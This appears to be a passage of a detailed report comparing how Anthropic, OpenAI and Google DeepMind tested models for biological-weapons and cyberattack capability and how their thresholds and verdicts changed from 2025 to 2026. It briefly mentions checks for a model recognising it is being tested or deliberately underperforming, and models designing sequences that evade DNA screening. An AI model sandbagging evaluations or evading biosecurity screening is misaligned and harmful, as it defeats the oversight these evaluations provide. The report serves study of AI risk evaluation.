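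Google DeepMind's decision is even harder to check. Ho and Berg considered automated question-and-answer tests the only biological evaluations whose results outsiders could clearly interpret. By their count in June 2025, these tests made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, compared with about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. But Google DeepMind based its verdict on Deep Think mainly on the red-teaming, the part it disclosed least about.

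*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that developers often underestimate their models by testing them without important tools or letting them give up early. SecureBio's trouble with the 15-second answers shows how this can happen. Under a preset threshold, such a fault would just count as a low score. Experts can allow for it if they notice it, but readers have to trust that they did.

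A company can combine the two approaches by publishing a mark, departing from it when there is good reason, and explaining why. Because Anthropic's marks were public, readers could see that it had been more cautious about Claude Opus 4 than its own numbers required. Google DeepMind could do something similar with its survey, which already collected experts' estimates of success and time saved. It could publish the typical answers, and how large an increase would count as substantial, without revealing the scenarios.

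Google DeepMind has so far relied on overall judgment. When it revised its framework in September 2025, it described its process as a "holistic" assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

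As with Claude Sonnet 4, the lack of a clear argument matters most for o3, the model OpenAI cleared. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it released a dangerous model without the protections its own policy required. The published scores give little reason to think o3 was much less capable.

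## Whether the rated models were equally capable in biology

Each company mostly compared its new model with its own earlier ones, so the test results give little basis for comparing Claude Opus 4 with ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The closest thing to a shared test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which all three developers used in some form.

### One virology test in three forms

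The full test has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Ho and Berg explain that SecureBio recommends a multiple-select format, in which an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement in a list and no incorrect one. SecureBio also tested expert virologists in this format. They averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

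Anthropic appears to have used this form, since it compares Claude with scientists who answered questions in their own speciality. OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions with an average human score of 40%. It calls them multiple-choice but does not say whether a question could have several correct answers. Google DeepMind used an earlier version of the test, with one correct answer per question.

Whether a model outscores humans can depend on which version of the test is used. GPT-4o beat the human average on OpenAI's version but scored 19% on SecureBio's, slightly below the experts' average.

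Multiple-select scores are low because a person must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, they get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵), which is about the experts' average. A model that was right 85% of the time on each statement, 11 percentage points better, could double that score to 44%. Guessing would score about 3% on such a question, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one correct answer, so 40% is a much better result on a multiple-select question than on a single-answer one.

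Developers also differ over whether to include questions with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, gives results only for the text questions and omits 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test. Leaving out the image questions can raise a score. GPT-5 scored about five points higher on SecureBio's text questions than on the whole test.

### Scores from a single tester

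The table gives scores that SecureBio obtained in 2025 on the full multiple-select test. The figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that compiles published results.

| | Score | Developer's verdict on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | Below CBRN-3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | Below the CBRN alert threshold |
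| GPT-5, reasoning version | 41.4% | May have reached High |
| o3 | 43.8% at first; 42.0% in August | Below High |

o3 scored highest even though OpenAI had cleared it, so the developers' verdicts don't follow the order of the scores. TakeOverBench also lists Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released under ASL-3, at 43%. However, the only source TakeOverBench cites is older than that model, so the score may come from a different tester. If the scores are comparable, o3 did about as well on practical virology as two models that their developers put under stronger safeguards.

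The scores of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are too close to rank the three models. SecureBio's two results for o3 differ by 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between o3 and either of the others. A score near 40% on 322 questions also has a margin of error of about five points either way, if the questions are treated as a sample of all those SecureBio could have asked. The gap of about six points between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more likely to be real, but both models had been cleared.

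None of the three models that received the first warnings is in the table, but SecureBio compared ChatGPT agent with o3 on a few virology questions and found them about equal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each went through the same long virology exercise ten times. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts. The team counted each refusal as zero, so a low score could reflect a model's safeguards as much as its ability.

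Refusals have remained a problem for outside testers. In its April 2026 tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on human pathogens, and a model listed as "Opus 4" refused more than 90%. Both scored higher than every other model on the questions they did answer, but the few that "Opus 4" answered may have been unusually easy. A precautionary verdict makes this problem worse, because the resulting safeguards also block outsiders trying to check what the model can do.

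SecureBio now runs a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies, all computed with the same procedure and settings. This removes the differences in format, but a tester still needs the developer's cooperation to get past the safeguards.

### Models beat the experts before any warning

According to SecureBio, an AI model first outperformed human virologists on its test in February 2024, fifteen months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 75%. The developers issued no warnings for these models like those of 2025.

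So none of the companies treated beating experts on this test as enough to reach its threshold. They may have been too slow to react, or the test may measure knowledge that an attacker needs but that is far from enough. Google DeepMind interprets its multiple-choice tests in the second way. If that interpretation is right here, then once a company's models had outscored the experts, the test could no longer do much to show that they were below the threshold.

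This helps to explain a disagreement about whether the test was "saturated". Anthropic called it saturated in its report on Claude Opus 4 because the model had exceeded the human baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Later results support their view. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48%, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 reached 52%. The test could still rank models in 2025, but developers could no longer use it to show that a model knew less than an expert.

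The test conditions also limit the comparison with experts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. A virologist whose experiment fails can usually take longer, ask a colleague and try again.

### Epoch AI's critique of the tests

Ho and Berg examined eight AI developers' biological tests in their critique for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They gave several reasons why good results were not strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

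Part of their argument is about the quality of the public tests. They considered SecureBio's test the most informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to look up. They thought less of ProtocolQA, the source of OpenAI's questions about faulty protocols, because a real attacker could read the correct published protocol. Another common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resembled a science quiz.

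Ho and Berg also pointed out that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another's private tests. For example, nobody had published a result for OpenAI's o4-mini in Anthropic's planning trial, although it was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. A company that tests less thoroughly may therefore appear to have a safer model. They saw outside testers as a partial remedy, because a developer has an incentive to underreport a capability that would require it to add safeguards.

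The sceptics' other objection was that written tests leave out the physical work. Laboratory biology depends partly on manual skill learned through practice, and an attacker also needs equipment and materials. Ho and Berg did not think this objection was decisive, because virologists did not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

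No developer appears to have answered the critique by name, but Anthropic addressed most of the same objections in September 2025. It agreed that a quiz is not enough and that a written planning trial is an imperfect proxy for a real attack. It argued that materials and equipment have become less of an obstacle because DNA synthesis is cheaper, reagents come in standard kits and machines are easily available. It also noted that a similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, and it took its own results as a sign that models had improved since then. It pointed to a larger study it was helping to fund for evidence from a real laboratory.

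Google DeepMind conceded in November 2025 that the "disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk" was an open question, especially where hands-on knowledge matters. OpenAI usually cautions that its tests give a lower bound on a model's capability, because better prompting or tools might raise the score. Ho and Berg had a different concern, that even a very high score might not mean the model could help someone build a working weapon.

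### Novices answering questions with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues tested part of that chain by giving biology questions to people as well as models. For the question-and-answer tests, they recruited ten people from mostly non-scientific fields such as English and psychology. The participants alternated between tasks with only ordinary internet access and tasks where they could also use several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

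On 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, a 5.4-fold uplift that exceeds the upper mark Anthropic had set for its planning trial. The experts averaged 22.2%. Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues give a larger headline figure, 4.16, because they compare the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentages.

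These ratios probably overstate the uplift for the people described in the companies' thresholds. Ten people with little scientific training start from a very low baseline, but Anthropic and OpenAI both assume a novice with some technical education. A biology student would probably score higher than 5% without help.

The novices also got less out of the models than they could have. On a test of molecular biology, they averaged 25.3% with assistance, while the best model scored 49.2% alone. On the long virology exercise, participants with models did no better than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and did not have to search for it.

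### The laboratory trial

The larger study Anthropic had mentioned was the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, the best available evidence on whether such gains carry over to physical work. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The five tasks were pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

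About four-fifths of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were therefore much closer to the novices described in CBRN-3 and High than Zhang and colleagues' participants were. Everyone received four hours of general training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

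At first, the model group could use Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3 and o4-mini, among others. It gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. Hong and colleagues list only one of the three models behind the first warnings, Claude Opus 4, and not ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

Only about one in twenty participants in each group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The team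 compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result is only modest evidence of a benefit.

The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants who used them ordered their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

This pattern does not fit the simplest version of the argument about manual skill. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor. That agrees with Anthropic's earlier pilot with eight people. Assembling DNA proved much harder, even though it depends more on working out the right design, which a language model might be expected to help with.

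How participants used the models may also have limited the benefit. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual task. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. A test with expert-written questions would miss these difficulties.

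Almost everyone had expected more participants to succeed. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues reported forecasts of 12% and 27%.

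The forecasters underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial does not show that they were wrong about uplift. Their forecasts imply a 2.25-fold uplift (27 ÷ 12), which falls within the 95% range of the trial's main result, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62).

### Whether this was the trial Google DeepMind cited

When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it cited preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which was the same trial that Hong and colleagues reported. Hong and most of the team worked at Active Site, and one of the people who ran the trial wrote in an article published by METR (2026) that Active Site was formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. Parry and colleagues also report the change of name. Google DeepMind's description matches in other details too, since it described a randomised trial that recruited novices, had an internet-only control group, included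 Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models and received funding from the Frontier Model Forum.

Through the Forum, the companies whose models were tested helped pay for the trial. A Forum representative sat on the advisory board, and the team consulted the funders on some aspects of the design. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. The team also registered the main outcome in advance, which left less room for anyone to choose a convenient result.

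### What the trial implies for the three verdicts

The trial can't show whether one company's model was more capable than another's, because participants could switch between them. If Claude had helped and Gemini had misled people, or the other way round, the combined result would hide the difference.

It does provide some evidence about each model that was available throughout. People who can choose among several models should do at least as well as people who have only one, provided they can tell which gives the best advice. If they can, no single model is likely to have given these novices much more help than the whole set did. This applies most directly to Claude Opus 4. Extending it to ChatGPT agent and Deep Think requires assuming that they would have been little better at helping with lab work than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively. The agent's main advantage was finding and combining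 sources, which might have helped with some of the planning.

The strength of this result as evidence against each verdict depends on the threshold. Read strictly, OpenAI's High requires that the model "enables" novices to create a threat, and very few participants in either group finished even the core tasks. Anthropic requires only significant assistance, so helping someone get further through the steps might count even if they never finish. Google DeepMind's baseline is the closest match to the trial's control group, which had the internet but no generative AI. But its threshold concerns a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, and the trial tested only a few of the skills needed to do that.

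The result makes it less likely, but still possible, that the mid-2025 models had crossed these thresholds. All three companies had made their decisions before it was published. They had almost no laboratory evidence at the time, and precautions were a reasonable response to the written tests, even if the models later proved less useful in the laboratory than those tests had suggested.

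## Verdicts after the thresholds were rewritten

Google DeepMind redefined its weapons threshold seven weeks after its warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but kept the name, CBRN Uplift Level 1. Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 in 2026 with a threshold that has a different name, and still uses "ASL-3" for the safeguards. Anyone who follows only the labels could therefore mistake a new threshold for the old one.

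### Google DeepMind's new definition

Until September 2025, a model reached Uplift Level 1 if its help with scientific protocols substantially increased the ability of an actor with few resources to cause a mass casualty event. Under the version of 22 September, Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to attackers with few or moderate resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of "reference scenarios". These are possible attacks that the company has worked through using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment.

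Some of these changes make the level easier to reach. Someone with moderate resources faces fewer other obstacles than someone with very few, so the same advice is more likely to lead to an attack. The help also no longer has to concern scientific protocols, so advice on logistics could count if a reference scenario includes it.

The clause about harm probably has the opposite effect. Expected harm weights the size of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.25% to about 1.5%, as in the earlier four-step example, and one group attempts the attack each year. The model adds about 12 expected deaths a year if a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, and about 12,000 if it would kill a million. The model is equally capable in both cases, and both attacks would be mass casualty events under the old definition, but the first might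 fall short of the new one even if the second meets it.

"Severe" could also describe a single attack instead of the expected total. On that reading, any added chance of a severe attack might count. The level would then be easier to reach than before, because the old definition required a substantial increase in ability.

Google still describes a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. But expected harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks and how well DNA suppliers and health services stop them. If those defences improved, a model could drop below the level without becoming less capable.

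Google DeepMind made the change to assess real-world harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. That suggests the company meant the level to be more selective.

There is a good case for defining thresholds by expected harm. High scores on written tests may not translate into success in a laboratory, so a threshold based on them could trigger costly safeguards for little benefit. But expected harm is much harder to measure. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data. Outsiders can rerun a virology test on a new model, but they have no comparable way to check a company's estimate of how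 many attacks to expect.

### What changed between the verdicts

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had not reached the CCL and that Gemini 3 Pro was below even the alert threshold. The table separates the possible reasons.

| | Deep Think, August 2025 | Deep Think, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New | The same | New, and better on some biology tests |
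| Definition of the CCL | February 2025 | Not specified | September 2025 |
| Evidence | Question sets, expert red-teaming, outside tests | "Subsequent analysis" | Question sets, expert red-teaming, outside tests, early results of a laboratory trial |
| Verdict | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided | CCL not reached | Neither reached |

Google DeepMind reversed its verdict on the same model, Deep Think, so the evidence, the definition or both must have changed. It credited its "subsequent analysis" but gave no details. It wrote "under the updated FSF" (its Frontier Safety Framework) about Gemini 3 Pro but not about Deep Think, which suggests that it judged Deep Think by the old definition. If so, further study showed that the August warning was a false alarm. If it used the new definition, Deep Think might still have been above the old threshold.

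The November report also reworded the August verdict slightly. Google DeepMind had originally written that it needed more evaluation to determine whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, but now wrote that it had initially been unable to rule this out. The later wording makes the original concern sound a little stronger, since a company can need more evaluation simply because it hasn't finished testing.

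The model, the evidence and the definition had all changed by the time Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The change of model is the least likely explanation for the different verdict, because Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on some biology questions and did about as well on others. Google DeepMind linked the result to the new framework, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity under that framework.

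Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro only against the new wording, so the change from Deep Think's "alert" to "no alert" is poor evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous. A second verdict under the old wording would have shown whether the change came from the definition or the evidence.

### The biology assessment of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller set on the final one. The model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a public collection of practical biology questions, most notably on planning how to clone DNA. Its score on SecureBio's virology test did not change significantly.

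On open-ended questions, the model's answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already on the web. They also lacked the detail an attacker with low or medium resources would need.

In the red-teaming, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. For each stage, they had a short summary of what a person could learn from the internet alone, and they tried to get something more useful from the model. This made the baseline clearer than in the Deep Think red-teaming, where testers disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

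Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time in gathering public information. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

The verdict depends partly on how much weight time savings are given. Google DeepMind had asked Deep Think's testers how much time the model would save an attacker, so it presumably considered saved time a form of uplift. In November, it decided that the time Gemini 3 Pro saved was too small a benefit to add expected harm at a severe scale. A large saving might have counted as significant assistance under the old definition, and it could also matter under the new one, because an attacker who needs two months of reading instead of two years may be less likely to give up.

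Outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users in chemistry and biology, but that it gave less trained users minimal and sometimes negative help. This is only partly reassuring, because the threshold classifies attackers by their resources and so would include a trained biologist with a modest budget. The laboratory trial that Google DeepMind cited has a similar limitation because its participants were novices, and it used Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the new model.

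Google DeepMind wrote that its results "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would give such attackers uplift leading to severe harm. This is a weaker finding than evidence that the model would not give them such uplift. Although the verdict had changed, the company kept its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution.

### The lower level that Google added in 2026

In April 2026, Google kept the September definition and added a tracked capability level below it. A model reaches this lower level if its uplift to the same kinds of attackers creates a "material risk" of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model like Deep Think, which experts thought gave substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, might reach only the lower level.

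*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower level because it prompts precautions earlier, but criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice and for not fully justifying its choice of levels. The first criticism also applies to the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, because readers cannot tell how much harm the model would have had to add to reach the CCL.

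Under the 2026 framework, Google's response to a model reaching the alert threshold may also include "updating the alert threshold", if the model is still distant from the CCL and the risks remain acceptable. This makes sense because the threshold is supposed to predict whether a model will reach a CCL before the next assessment. But "below the alert threshold" can then mean different things for successive models, even while the definition of the CCL stays the same.

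Google also raised its recommended security for the CBRN level, from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+" meant to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This brings the recommended security closer to ASL-3. Google did not change the definition of the capability.

By October 2026, Google's CBRN assessments had two parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers the critical and tracked levels separately. It also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

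### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's new thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and they distinguish known weapons from new ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

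CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. The model's help has to cover the whole process, from designing the agent to deploying it.

CB-1 is narrower than CBRN-3. It excludes radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as weapons that could injure only a few people. It also uses the stricter of Anthropic's two 2025 wordings, which requires the model to help with both getting a weapon and using it. Against the same baseline, any model that reaches CB-1 would also have reached CBRN-3, but not necessarily vice versa.

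A model found to be above CB-1 is therefore also above the old threshold, but a model found to be below CB-1 may still be above the old one. Findings under Google DeepMind's old and new definitions do not carry over in either direction, because the new definition includes more attackers but probably requires more harm.

The change makes Anthropic's threshold more like the others in some respects. Since April 2025, OpenAI's High has covered only biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind also requires large-scale harm.

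All three companies now have two levels for these weapons, but the levels do not correspond. Anthropic and OpenAI use the lower level for novices and known weapons, and the upper level for new weapons. Both of Google's levels concern attackers with low to medium resources and differ only in how much harm would follow. Google has no CBRN level for the well-resourced team described in CB-2.

CB-2 replaced CBRN-4, which concerned raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. In November 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4 but called this conclusion "less clear" than it would have liked. In an uplift trial, participants with Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those with earlier models, but they still made enough errors to render their protocols unworkable.

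Much of Anthropic's uncertainty came from the threshold. The company knew little about how state programmes work, partly because it could not access the relevant information, and it expected that ruling out CBRN-4 might soon become "difficult or impossible under the current regime". CB-2 should be easier to assess, since testers can compare a model with specialists without knowing what separates one state's programme from another's. But a model's margin below CBRN-4 cannot be compared with a later model's margin below CB-2.

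### The verdict on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 verdict was again precautionary. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, but Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had already "conservatively treated" as CB-1.

By this reasoning, every stronger model gets the same verdict as its predecessor, although Anthropic may never have established that the first model was above the threshold. The reasoning is sound as a rule for choosing safeguards, but it adds no evidence about whether any of the models is above the threshold.

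Anthropic ran three automated tests related to CB-1:

- **Long virology tasks.** Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two tasks, against a mark of 0.80. Opus 4 had scored 0.83 and 0.72 on the two such tasks in May 2025.
- **SecureBio's virology test.** Opus 5 scored 59%, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22.1% for human experts.
- **DNA screening.** Opus 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens. Anthropic would have had a "low" level of concern if it had succeeded for all ten.

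In 2025, Anthropic said a score above 0.80 on the long tasks would rule a model in. It now calls such a score "notable". Opus 5 exceeded 0.80 on both tasks, but Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had reached CB-1. The same score has become weaker evidence, even though Anthropic says it has changed the tests only to keep them compatible with its tools.

For CB-2, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests. In the first, models had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. Opus 5 did better on average than at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. In the second, it had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly, and it did better using its own reasoning than a specialised protein model did. Overall, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's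 strongest model in this area, and sometimes slightly better.

These results alone would not have made a convincing case that Opus 5 was below CB-2, so Anthropic also relied on evidence from longer projects. It gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one, it abandoned part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours.

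According to Anthropic, Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. A model with that weakness would be a poor replacement for a leading specialist, so the experiment is relevant to CB-2. But there were only three runs, and Anthropic might be able to fix the habit without making the model more knowledgeable. The comparison with Mythos 5 can also show that Opus 5 is below CB-2 only if Mythos 5 is below it too.

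Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5, because it did not think the model went beyond Mythos 5. It therefore had less evidence of these kinds for this verdict than for the one on Opus 4, although the tests it did run were harder.

The protections on Opus 5 are still called ASL-3. They include real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, and security against theft. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, but it now also blocks some content related to chemical weapons. The ASL-3 label refers to a different capability threshold on Opus 5 than it did on Opus 4, and to somewhat broader safeguards.

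### Whether Anthropic settled the question about Opus 4

Anthropic originally called its use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", in a statement that Ho and Berg quote. "Provisional" suggested that Anthropic might later reach a firmer conclusion, but in a later account of the decision it repeated its original explanation, that it could not rule out CBRN-3.

Anthropic sounded more certain about Opus 4.5, writing that it had applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". By July 2026 it was again describing such verdicts as conservative, which makes it less likely that it had ever found firm evidence that Opus 4 was above CBRN-3. Such evidence may still have existed, because CB-1 is the narrower threshold, and a company could be sure that a model had reached CBRN-3 but unsure about CB-1.

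Anthropic also has little practical reason to settle the question. Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic writes, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential", so it may discuss the matter in less detail. That is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but it means Anthropic may never publish the answer outsiders would need to compare Opus 4 with another company's model. Google DeepMind also kept its safeguards, but still reported a conclusion about Deep Think.

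### OpenAI's High verdicts

OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. It reached its High verdicts on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 under the April 2025 version, so those two verdicts are easier to compare with each other than Google DeepMind's verdicts on Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are.

Even so, OpenAI described the risk differently in its framework and in the system card's threshold for ChatGPT agent, and it used a third description to explain the verdict. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted that explanation, which was that the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This description includes the severity of the outcome, as Google DeepMind's threshold and CB-1 do, but does not specify whether the model must help with every step.

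Both verdicts were precautionary, and the second was mainly meant to prepare for more capable updates. If OpenAI gives a successor the same rating for the same reason, that will not show that it has crossed the threshold, just as Opus 5 was not shown to have crossed it when Anthropic treated Sonnet 4.6 as CB-1.

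## Cybersecurity verdicts

In mid-2025 the three companies agreed on what kind of biological danger to look for, but they had less in common on cyberattacks. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had two capability thresholds, Google DeepMind had two critical capability levels, and Anthropic had no threshold.

The companies built different cyberattack tests, allowed different numbers of attempts, and drew different conclusions from a similar pattern of successes and failures. Cyberattack capabilities should still be easier to compare than biological weapons capabilities, because testers can build a computer network and let a model try to break into it, without having to guess how a written answer would translate into laboratory work.

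### What the thresholds measure

The table gives the wording in force in mid-2025. A "hardened" target is one whose owner has taken steps to secure it.

| | What the model must do | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole attacks |
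| Critical (OpenAI) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Hardened targets, including many critical systems |
| Cyber Autonomy Level 1 (Google DeepMind) | "Drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks, for instance through full automation | Organisations with limited security |
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 (Google DeepMind) | Significantly assist high-impact attacks, cutting the overall cost or resources at least tenfold | Well-secured organisations or critical national infrastructure |
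| "ASL-3", informal (Anthropic) | Substantially help unsophisticated attackers, or let elite attackers run many more operations | Not specified |

Anthropic's policy required only ongoing assessment of cyber risk. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as shorthand for two levels of cyber risk, but neither label triggered any safeguards. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 solely because of the weapons verdict, so they are no evidence that the model was good at hacking.

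Cyber Autonomy Level 1 is probably the easiest of the formal thresholds to reach, because its targets are poorly defended. A model that reaches High by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets could almost certainly do the same to weaker ones, but a model that can automate attacks on weak targets may not be able to do so on hardened ones.

High and Cyber Uplift Level 1 are harder to rank, because OpenAI's wording is mainly about automation and Google DeepMind's is about cost. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 is spent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and $400,000 on everything else. A model that finds and exploits the vulnerabilities at no cost cuts the total to $400,000, a 2.5-fold reduction. That model could be High, since automated discovery and exploitation is one way to reach OpenAI's threshold. It would be far below Cyber Uplift Level 1, which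 would require the total to fall to $100,000.

The opposite result is possible for a model that cut the cost of every stage by 90% but still needed a skilled operator throughout. It would meet Google DeepMind's tenfold condition without automating anything from end to end. It might still be High, because OpenAI introduces its two examples with "including", which leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck.

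The companies also had different attacks in mind. One of Anthropic's informal ASL-3 scenarios was a large increase in small attacks by unsophisticated criminals. Anthropic put the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so even unremarkable attacks could do enormous damage if a model multiplied them. Google DeepMind's uplift level concerns only high-impact attacks. OpenAI's framework mentions the volume of existing attacks, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the risk in more detail and concentrates on sustained campaigns rather than phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware.

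### The tests of mid-2025

All three companies relied on capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some CTFs test a single skill, such as exploiting a faulty web page. Others require the model to move through several connected machines, which is closer to a real attack.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
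|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 30 | 12 | 10 to 50 |
| Main set of CTFs | 22 of 39 on Cybench, a public set | About the same as o3 on more than 100 public tasks | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard |
| Other CTFs | 31 of 58, including the Cybench tasks | – | 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard |
| Simulated networks | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | – |
| Company's statement | No formal threshold to cross | Below High | Alert threshold reached, CCLs not reached |

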